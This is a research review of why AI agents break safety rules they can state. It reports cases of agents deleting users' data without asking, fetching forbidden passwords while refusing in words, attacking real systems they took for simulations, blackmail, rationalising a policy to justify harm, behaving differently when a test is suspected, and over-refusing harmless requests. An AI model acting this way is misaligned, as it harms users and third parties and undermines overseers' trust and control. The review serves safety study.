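If written reasoning can go wrong and reveal harmful details, a developer might prefer a model that reaches the right decision without it. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to train the effect of written safety reasoning into a model's weights. They argue that a small update to the feed-forward layers can approximate the correction a written chain of thought would have made. They train these updates layer by layer, using reasoning about adversarial requests. The resulting model decides in a single pass through the network, and jailbreaks succeeded against it 43 percent less often than against strong alternatives.

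This can be reconciled with the evidence that models combine new facts poorly without writing out their reasoning. A jailbreak prompt already contains the harmful request, even if in disguise, and the model has to learn only one general response to it. It could do that with something like the steering vectors in the risky-choice experiments, which changed a model's behaviour without the model looking up a rule. The same model might still be unable to retrieve an unfamiliar company rule, connect it with a column called client_id and work out whose approval it needs. A lower success rate for jailbreaks therefore doesn't show whether a model can look up and apply a rule or has only learned a general response.

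Without the written step, the agent's mistakes would also be harder to diagnose. OpenAI needed the suspicions that models wrote down to test whether awareness of being evaluated affected their covert actions. It urges developers to keep reasoning readable until they have better ways to study deception.

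## Agents that know a rule and break it during a task

A model that judges risks well in conversation may still take those risks when it works with tools. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* by testing nine models on the same situations in three ways.

### One set of situations, three tests

Tang and colleagues started from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools by making up the output of each command. They ran several agents on its 144 tasks and had a language model pick out the runs in which an agent did something risky. After they removed duplicates and checked the rest by hand, 328 runs remained. They turned each run into three tests:

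1. *Knowledge.* The model reads an abstract summary of a situation and an action, and says whether the action is risky. In one summary, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
2. *Identification.* The model reads the run itself, including the request, the commands and their output, and says whether it is risky.
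3. *Execution.* The model takes over the run just before the first risky action and continues the task. A language model scores the safety of its actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

All nine models passed the knowledge test more than 98 percent of the time. On average, they passed the identification test 78.2 percent of the time and the execution test 13.3 percent. The execution figure doesn't estimate how often agents act safely in general, because the test used only situations in which some agent had already misbehaved.

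In one failed execution test, a user asked Claude 3 Opus to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. A search returned two items, both marked as in progress, and one was a reminder to study for a maths exam. The model deleted them without asking. As with archive_07, the reason to pause appeared only in a tool's output.

More capable models did not have a smaller gap between identification and execution (the correlation with general ability was −0.06). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 passed the execution test 15.6 percent of the time.

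### Comparing the tests with recall, recognition and compliance

The knowledge test comes closest to measuring recall, but it doesn't require the model to state a rule. The summary gives the category and often points to the fault, with phrases such as "without checking whether they matter". The right answer was always "risky", so a model that called everything risky would have got full marks on the first two tests. The near-perfect knowledge scores are therefore weak evidence that the models could tell risky actions from safe ones.

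Identification resembles recognition, but the model gets help that a working agent lacks. It is asked to look for a risk, and it sees the finished run, including the harmful action. A model could pass this test and still overlook the same risk while working.

To follow a rule during a task, an agent must recognize that the rule applies and then comply with it, and a failure doesn't show which step went wrong. The agent that deleted the exam reminder may never have considered that the reminder mattered, or it may have considered this and deleted it anyway because the user had asked. Either failure could explain the drop of 65 percentage points between identification and execution.

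How hard it is to comply also depends on whether the agent can finish the task safely. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests agents on paired scenarios that differ in this respect. If the agent in the server task can free 40 GB by clearing a cache, it can comply by just choosing a different folder. If archive_07 is the only large folder, it has to leave the job unfinished. Tang and colleagues' execution test doesn't separate these situations.

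### Reminders and second opinions

Tang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a safety prompt that gave the agent general guidelines on avoiding risks. The second was a *verifier*, another copy of the same model that checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. A further copy, the *abstractor*, first rewrites the run as a general description for the verifier. If the action looks risky and the user hasn't confirmed it, the verifier objects and the agent proposes something else.

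| Model | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety prompt | Execution with verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
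| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The safety prompt probably taught the models little, since they could already judge these risks when the risks were summarized for them. It may have worked by reminding them to look for risks, which would help recognition. But such guidelines also put safety ahead of finishing quickly, which would help compliance. The agents' helpfulness scores rose as well, so they did not become safer just by doing less.

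The verifier gives clearer evidence. It has the same weights as the agent, and therefore the same knowledge, but it is asked about risk and has no task to finish. Agents often changed course after the verifier objected, which suggests that many of them had not noticed the problem.

The abstractor's effect also suggests that the difficulty lies in recognizing when a rule applies. A user asked an agent based on GPT-4o mini to email a trading history to an accountant, whose address was in a file. The file contained three addresses. Without the abstractor, the verifier gave a general privacy warning and flagged the dates as wrong, so the agent corrected the dates and sent the email. With the abstractor, the description showed that the agent had found several addresses and had not asked the user to confirm anything, and the agent then stopped and asked.

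The abstractor states the relevant category, so the verifier no longer has to work it out from the details. Writing "these are customer records" would do the same for the agent at archive_07. Tang and colleagues measured the abstractor's separate contribution mainly on GPT-4o mini, with only small checks on other models.

These models therefore seem to have failed most often at recognition, though not only there. Even with both aids, the agents failed about 30 percent of the tests. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and tests of newer ones give more evidence of failures in compliance.

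### Refusing in words while acting through tools

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on requests for confidential data in areas such as medicine, finance and law. Most of the requests used a jailbreak. The models had simulated tools with descriptions saying that the tools gave access to sensitive data. Cartagena and Teixeira counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in its final message.

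All six models at least sometimes refused a request and still made a forbidden call. When the prompt told the agent to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs. When the prompt instead encouraged the agent to use its tools, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused (79 percent), and Claude did so in 7 percent of its refusals.

The refusal comes after the tool calls, so in some of these cases the model may have fetched the records, realised only then what they were, and declined to pass them on. Realising this late would not prevent the harm if the tool call had deleted the records, as when an agent deletes archive_07.

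In other cases, the model recognised the problem first. An automated keyword search found that in 222 of 254 failed runs, Claude had identified the attack in its reasoning. In one of these, it noted that the prompt was a jailbreak and decided not to help bypass security. It then requested four sets of live passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would block the request if the user was not allowed to have them. An agent could delete archive_07 on the same assumption, that the system would block the command if approval were missing.

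The safety prompt reduced forbidden calls for every model. The share of runs with no forbidden calls rose from 31 to 73 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 80 to 95 percent for Claude. But Claude's lead came mostly from using no tools at all, which it did in 74 percent of runs under the neutral prompt. Each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 percent of the runs where it used at least one tool.

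*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models behaved less safely when they had working tools, even with the same prompts and policies. It attributes the failures mainly to how the models chose actions and less to poor understanding of the rules.

### Newer models and openly harmful requests

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of 30 models, with 194,400 trials in five languages. Each request asked for something plainly wrong but was presented as an ordinary office task, such as setting a recruitment filter to show only men. The tools were neutral, so any harm could come only from how a model used them.

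The models made a substantive tool call, meaning one that could change something and had real content, in 16,822 trials. In 8.57 percent of these, a judge model found that the agent had taken the harmful action while refusing or objecting to it. For example, Qwen3-14B tried to arrange a bribe while stating that bribery was illegal. Across models, the rate ranged from zero to 50 percent, with Llama 4 Scout the highest.

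Three recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, made no substantive calls, so their rate is undefined. Poor tool use could also keep a model from making harmful calls, but it doesn't explain Gemini's result, because Gemini completed all 110 legitimate tasks that Bonás and colleagues set for comparison.

Further evidence suggests that newer commercial models are better at refusing openly harmful requests. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) used a text-only test to see whether models would help with harms they could identify when asked to analyse them. Five open models helped in 4 percent of cases involving human trafficking and 79 percent of those involving surveillance. Among newer closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 gave harmful help in 0.2 percent of responses and GPT-5.2 in 9 percent, but Bugaud accessed both through a commercial product that may have added its own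 filters.

This progress may not extend to the intermediate steps of a task. In both tests, the request described the harm, so the model could refuse before starting. In the server task, the request is harmless and the agent needs to change its plan partway through. The same was true for the email agents that resorted to blackmail.

### Information that does not control the action

A model can also contain the information it needs and not use it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. In its answers, the model flagged 45 percent of the hazards. But a probe trained on the model's internal activity scored a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2 percent of the time.

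The gap is smaller than it appears, because these numbers measure different things and a better method of reading the model's answers raised the share of flagged hazards to 73 percent. The probe may also have detected the source of the text. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that detected only the source would have scored about 83 percent.

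Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the model by changing its internal activity. With their best method, the model caught 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but it also got 4 of 65 previously correct answers wrong. The model was small, and it answered questions without using tools.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in a setting closer to an agent's work. Three open models with 24 to 32 billion weights were each given a task, a policy and a choice of tool calls. One of the calls would work but break the policy. Sometimes a model correctly judged that this call should be blocked, yet preferred it when choosing what to do next.

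Probes showed that the models still had information about whether the call was allowed when they chose an action. Chen and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity to push their judgement strongly towards "block". This changed their preference for the forbidden action at most 4 percent as much as intervening directly on the choice of action did. The internal activity that controlled the models' judgement therefore had little effect on their actions.

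A further test suggests that writing the judgement down affects what the model does. Mistral Small had to state its judgement before acting. Changing the internal activity behind that judgement shifted the action strongly when it switched the stated word between "allow" and "block", but had almost no effect when the word stayed the same. This fits the earlier evidence that models use a conclusion more readily once it is in the text. An agent that has internally represented that archive_07 contains customer records may therefore be safer if it has to write down whether deletion is allowed before deleting anything.

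In these experiments, the policy was in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall it. Their failures show that a model may break a rule even when the rule is in its prompt.

### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it.

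Before publishing the software, Mythos 5 wrote that doing this on the real internet would not be okay, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. To test whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, Anthropic showed each piece of tool output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of it. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so only about 1 percent of the time during the task.

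This difference is partly because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the working model often didn't address the question. But in 72 percent of cases the working model described the evidence as part of the simulation. It seems to have known the rule but misjudged whether it applied. The contrast between the copies and the working model resembles the one between Tang and colleagues' identification and execution tests.

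A further experiment complicates that reading. Anthropic restarted the task just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it continued with harmful actions about as often as before. It stopped publishing the software on the public internet only when it was told unambiguously that the target was there, and in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

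A rule against attacking real systems should also apply when a system might be real. By that standard, Mythos 5 had recognised enough that it should have stopped, and it broke the rule by continuing. It may have rationalised doing so, like the models that invented excuses for harmful requests, but Anthropic found only weak evidence in the model's internal activity that it doubted its own account.

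Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified its target as a real company but did not check whether it had permission to attack. It assumed that the exercise covered the company because the fictional target had the same name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Reminders lost their effect quickly. When a message restating the limits of the task was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped 90 percent of the time. When it had taken three turns since the message, it stopped only 40 percent of the time. A model can therefore carry on with what it was doing even when its prompt contains a recent rule against it.

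A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity. The models in these incidents had been told to carry out an attack and were running without the usual safeguards. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Unknown training, automated judges and simulated tools

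We can't tell from these observations how a model learned the rule it broke, because commercial models learn from demonstrations and scores as well as from statements. Tang and colleagues suggest that the gaps may come from safety training that consists mostly of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail by Claude 4 models the same way. If they are right, the failures are evidence that demonstrations in chat carry over poorly to agents, but they are little evidence about rules taught as statements.

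The rates also depend on the scoring method. Tang and colleagues used a language model as judge, following ToolEmu's design. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that ToolEmu's original judge agreed only moderately with human raters (0.478, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They avoided this problem by identifying forbidden calls with fixed rules in their own benchmark. In *Lumen-bench*, one of the researchers checked 83 of the judge's decisions and agreed with only two thirds of its verdicts that a model had objected and acted anyway. Correcting for such errors would raise the 8.57 percent to about 13 percent, with a plausible range from 5 to 24 percent.

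Simulated tools could bias the results in either direction. OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when they suspected a test, so simulations may make agents look safer than they are. But an agent that correctly spots a simulation may also take risks it would otherwise avoid. Mythos 5 justified its actions by saying that nothing around it was real, and in Anthropic's copy of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

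## Changing the training data so that stated rules get used

A safety prompt or a verifier can catch an agent's mistakes while it works, but someone has to add one to every deployment. A developer can instead use *data augmentation*, which adds rewritten, extended or worked versions of existing content to the training data. For a stated rule, the additions can range from new wordings to full examples of an agent recalling the rule halfway through a task.

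### Six additions for one rule

The table gives one item of each type for the rule about customer records and marks which items are demonstrations.

| Type | Example | Failure it addresses | Demonstration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Customer records stay where they are until someone approves their deletion in writing. | Recall | No |
| Consequence | A table with client_id and invoice_date columns holds customer records, so deleting it needs written approval. | Recognition | No |
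| Reason | Nobody can restore a deleted record, and a customer may need it in a dispute. Written approval shows who accepted that risk. | Compliance | No |
| Subrule | A chat message approves a deletion only if it names the folder. | Compliance, when an agent looks for a loophole | No |
| Worked case | An agent clearing space on a backup server opens the index of folder Q3_old and sees client_id and invoice_date columns. It leaves the folder alone and asks the records manager for written approval. | Recognition during a task | Yes |
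| Written reasoning | The same session, with the agent's reasoning before it acts: these columns identify customers, deleting customer records needs written approval, and nobody has given any. | Recall during a task, and acting on it | Yes |

None of the items mentions archive_07, so a developer could still use that folder to test the model. Some sentences fall between statements and demonstrations. For example, "Deleting the invoices_2021 table needs written approval" applies the rule to a particular table but doesn't show anyone acting on it.

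In Liu and colleagues' method, a language model sorts the contents of a company's policy into four types and writes different training text for each. For conditional rules that require complex reasoning, it writes simulated scenarios in which the rules must be applied, whereas ordinary training on policy text focuses on memorising the text.

### Inferences written out in advance

Language models reason better about facts in their prompt than about facts they learned in training. To make up for this, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, put training documents in a model's prompt, asked it to write down what followed from them, and added its inferences to the fine-tuning data. In one version, the model rephrased and reversed single sentences. In the other, it had the whole training set in its prompt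 and wrote down what one document implied given the rest.

They tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash with four sets of invented facts:

- the fictional celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, in 3,600 training examples
- 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten examples
- 69 pairs of statements from which a conclusion follows, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon"
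- a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects under nonsense names, described in 2,200 short articles

After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts was again near zero. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it was almost perfect, and fine-tuning on the augmented data did about as well. Augmentation also helped on the other three datasets, and on the hierarchy it often beat having the documents in the prompt. Accuracy stayed low on the hardest hierarchy questions, where the only fact the model had learned about a category was which larger category it belonged to.

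One kind of question in the hierarchy closely resembles the inference about archive_07. The articles state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and the model has to conclude that gruds are rony. But once the augmented data contains "gruds are rony", the model only has to recall it. Lampinen and colleagues likewise describe the added text as making hidden information explicit. The method moves the inference into training and doesn't necessarily make the model better at combining facts while it answers.

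### Questions that the model writes for itself

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, compared several of these additions. They wrote 75 plausible but invented news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events, with five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. For example, one item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one of its questions is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (28).

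The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on either the news alone or one of three kinds of added text. For the added text, the model wrote paraphrases of each news item, implications of it, or questions about it. It then answered the questions in a separate conversation with the news in its prompt. Each method produced 1,024 short conversations per item.

All but the smallest models answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. In tests on the 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on paraphrases did not help, while implications and questions the model wrote itself helped significantly, with the questions working best overall. After training on the questions, the larger models were almost as accurate in mathematics and coding as they were with the news in the prompt, but a wider gap remained in the other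 subjects.

Slocum and colleagues' models had also made poor indirect use of a claim they had read only in paraphrases. The questions had an advantage over the other additions because the test also consisted of questions. An agent looking at a manifest has no question to answer, so self-written questions might help it less.

Park and colleagues also found that putting the news item at the start of the training conversation, before the question and answer, almost eliminated the benefit of the added text at every model size. They call this *contextual shadowing*. When the news is already in the context, the answer is easy to predict, so training on it barely changes the weights. Lampinen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their data, because augmentation worked better when they split documents into separate sentences.

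A model may therefore learn less from a handbook page that states the approval rule and then works through three cases than from the same cases without the rule. This is also a reason to delete the spec from each example before fine-tuning, as deliberative alignment does.

Order mattered within an answer too. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini an invented procedure for transforming formulas, in which 35ˣ becomes x³⁵ and "sin" becomes "meep". With eight training examples, the model did better if each answer began with a sentence naming the types of expression involved, but not if that sentence came after the answer. Naming the types was probably a useful step in working out the answer.

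### Reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues tested whether it helps more to explain rules or to make them more detailed. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules and the behaviour they require. The second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. They trained Qwen models on documents about each spec and then on demonstrations with written reasoning, using the same amount of text for each spec.

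In the tests with email agents, models trained on either longer spec misbehaved less than models trained on the bare rules. Li and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found that training on the bare rules had introduced *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its safety policy to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
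| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

In policy misuse, the model recalls the policy and knows it applies but fails to comply with it. In the archive_07 case, an agent that knew only the rule, without subrules or a reason, could argue that the employee's typed request to free 40 GB counts as written approval. A subrule that the approval must name the folder would rule out that argument. The reason for the rule, for example that someone accountable has to decide about these particular records, would also count against arguments that no subrule covers.

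The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the documents, because the reasoning in the demonstrations probably also differed between specs. Explaining reasons in documents may also have little effect without suitable demonstrations. In OpenAI's experiment on alignment midtraining, the stories explained why the AI had avoided the worse option, but they didn't improve results on agentic tests overall.

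### Searching for a rule at each step

A developer can also train a model to look for a rule whenever a step needs one. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (August 2026) places search markers in the training answers before every reasoning step after the first. At each marker, training rewards the model for attending to the rules needed for the next step and not to other rules, including those needed for the previous step.

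The accompanying test, RuleWorld, draws on 4.94 million arbitrary rules, such as "anything that enters a forest catches fire". In multi-step questions, the conclusion of one rule becomes the premise of the next. The table shows how often a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights answered correctly after this training, when the rules were in ordinary English.

| Rules available | One rule needed | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
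|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 84% | 64% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 60% | 16% | 24% |

Without the training, and with 1,000 rules in its prompt, the same model correctly answered 62 percent of single-rule questions and 6 percent of two-step questions. GPT-5.5, a much larger model, correctly answered 80 percent of single-rule questions but only 47 percent of multi-step ones with the same number of rules. Three other models received only the rules they needed and scored between 74 and 90 percent across all the tasks. Finding the right rule was therefore a large part of the difficulty. The same seems to be true for agents that overlook a risk they can identify when asked.

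With 10,000 rules, the trained model averaged 57 percent, while an untrained model averaged only 18 and 20 percent under two standard methods, even though both let it search several times.

However, accuracy fell sharply when the right rules were missing from the supplied collection. The results are evidence that training can teach a model when to look for a rule and which one to pick, but not that it can teach a model to recall the rule from its weights.

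### Reasoning from guidelines

The written reasoning in the last row of the augmented set resembles the training data that Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They asked GPT-4o to respond to harmful requests under guidelines that required it to reason in several steps, reflect on them, score their safety between 0 and 1, and base its answer on the scores. They kept the responses that followed the guidelines and refused the request, deleted the guidelines, and trained Llama 3.1 models on the remaining requests and responses. For comparison, they trained other copies on plain refusals to the same requests.

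The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Request | 8B, plain refusals | 8B, guideline reasoning | 70B, plain refusals | 70B, guideline reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| With a known jailbreak prompt | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| With a cipher-based jailbreak | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| In the past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| With a persuasive argument | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

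Wang and colleagues argue that the models trained on plain refusals already had the knowledge to resist these attacks but didn't use it reliably. As evidence, they drew 128 answers to each request and kept the best, which lowered the success rate of the disguised attacks by an average of 60 percent. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that refused at random 5 percent of the time would have a 99.9 percent chance of refusing at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.95¹²⁸).

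A smaller experiment comparing partial versions of the method is more informative. A model trained only to reason in steps gave in to 30 percent of the known jailbreak prompts, barely better than the 31.5 percent for a model trained on plain refusals. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered the rate to 11 percent, but the model could still give its own reasoning the worst possible score, 0.0, and then write the harmful answer. The rate fell to 4.5 percent when the reasoning in the training examples also ended by stating what the score meant for the answer.

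So a model could recall and recognise the danger in its reasoning and still break the rule. Similarly, if the reasoning in a training example stops at "these columns identify customers", an agent could learn to write that sentence and then delete the folder. The reasoning should also say what the rule means for the next command. However, all of these tests used chat requests, and none required the model to notice a problem partway through a task.

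### Whether added demonstrations concede the point

Much of the success so far came from training models on examples of what to do. A sceptic could say this proves that stated rules don't help. If an agent stops at archive_07 only after training on worked cases like Q3_old, it learned to stop from those cases, and the stated rule may have contributed nothing.

This objection to the evidence is correct. An experiment that adds worked cases of a rule can't show that a model would have applied the rule from its statement alone. Even additions that aren't worked cases often supply the answer, as "gruds are rony" did. But developers have a different reason to care about augmentation: they can write worked cases for only some rules, and they want to know whether training on those cases teaches a model to use the other rules too.

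Two results suggest that models trained to use stated rules can also use new ones. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, the trained model also answered questions about rules from a collection it had never practised on. With 10,000 rules available, it scored 50.2 percent, 6.8 points lower than with rules from the original collection. Wang and colleagues tested their models on an attack that often works by inventing a role or scenario. Adding a new guideline about such roles to the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 68 to 14 percent in the small model trained on guideline reasoning. In the small model trained on plain refusals, the success rate stayed at 96 percent.

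In both experiments, though, the models were given the new rule when they answered. They had learned a general skill of using rules supplied to them, but an agent that has a rule only in its weights must also retrieve it.

Other favourable results concern good conduct in general. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training, in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. Kutasov and colleagues found that even superficial variety helped. When they added descriptions of tools to chat-based safety training, the model improved faster on agentic tests, even though the tools were never useful in the training itself. A model could improve in these ways without learning to apply any particular rule.

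The strongest evidence that practice with some rules doesn't carry over to others comes from Baines and colleagues, whose models had to retrieve the rules from their weights. The models practiced with five of the charter's rules, and the documents included worked cases of the other two. The documents helped less when those cases were removed, though removing them should have had little effect if practice with the five rules had taught the models to use the other two. Baines and colleagues conclude that a model needs demonstrations of a rule somewhere in training to learn it robustly. Practice also failed to carry over in the Python 4 experiment and, when models answered without writing out their reasoning, in the two-hop experiments.

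*Taken out of context* offers some positive evidence for rules in the weights. Demonstrations of some chatbots helped a model act on bare descriptions of others. Those demonstrations included recalling the description, while most of the Dispatch demonstrations gave only the chosen crew. Carry-over may therefore depend on whether the examples include recalling the rule or show only the resulting action.

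Researchers could test whether worked cases for some rules help a model apply other rules it has only seen stated. They could invent 40 office rules, each of which becomes relevant partway through a task. They would train one model on statements of all 40, and a second on the same statements plus worked cases with written reasoning for 20 of them. The difference between the two models on the other 20 rules would measure the effect. Training a third model on the worked cases, but not on the statements of the other 20 rules, would show how much of any gain came from the model becoming more cautious in general.

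### Over-refusal and other costs

Training a model to reason about safety rules can make it refuse harmless requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, both for STAR-1 and for their own method, in which the model looks up the rules with a tool. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five safety benchmarks and five benchmarks of harmless requests that look sensitive.

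| Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| STAR-1 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| STAR-1 plus harmless examples | 84.7% | 15.2% |
| Rule lookup without training | 96.6% | 22.7% |
| Rule lookup, trained by imitation | 97.2% | 15.0% |
| Rule lookup, then reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Even with a tool for looking up rules, the untrained model refused more harmless requests than the model trained on STAR-1, so access to the rules did not by itself prevent over-refusal. The large improvement came with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for helping with harmless requests. It also gave extra weight to looking up the rules or answering directly, whichever was rarer among the model's attempts. Judge models from the same family scored the answers in both training and testing, which may make the final result look better than it is.

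For an agent, the equivalent of over-refusal is asking for approval when no rule requires it. Both demonstrations in the augmented set end with a request for approval, so the set also needs cases where the agent acts without asking, such as opening an equally old folder, finding expired installation files and deleting them.

Augmentation can have other side effects. In the guideline experiment, the small model scored 43.6 percent on a test of tool use with the smaller training set, compared with 54.4 percent for plain refusals. With the larger set, it scored slightly higher than for plain refusals. Park and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a news item sometimes made a model worse at using the same item when it appeared in the prompt. If this happened with rules, a company that also pasted its policy into the prompt as a precaution might benefit less from doing so.

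The quality of the generated text also matters. In the experiment with invented formulas, naming the type of expression helped when a program wrote the sentences, but not when a language model wrote them from an untuned prompt. The method can also require a lot of text. At 1,024 conversations per item, as in *New News*, a spec with 300 rules would need about 307,000 conversations.

Worked cases that closely resemble a test can also make the test useless. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios much like their blackmail test. This lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received training of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A developer who trained an agent on dozens of folders like Q3_old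 would learn little from seeing it stop at archive_07. The developer would need to test it on a task where customer records appear in another form, such as an email attachment or a database backup.
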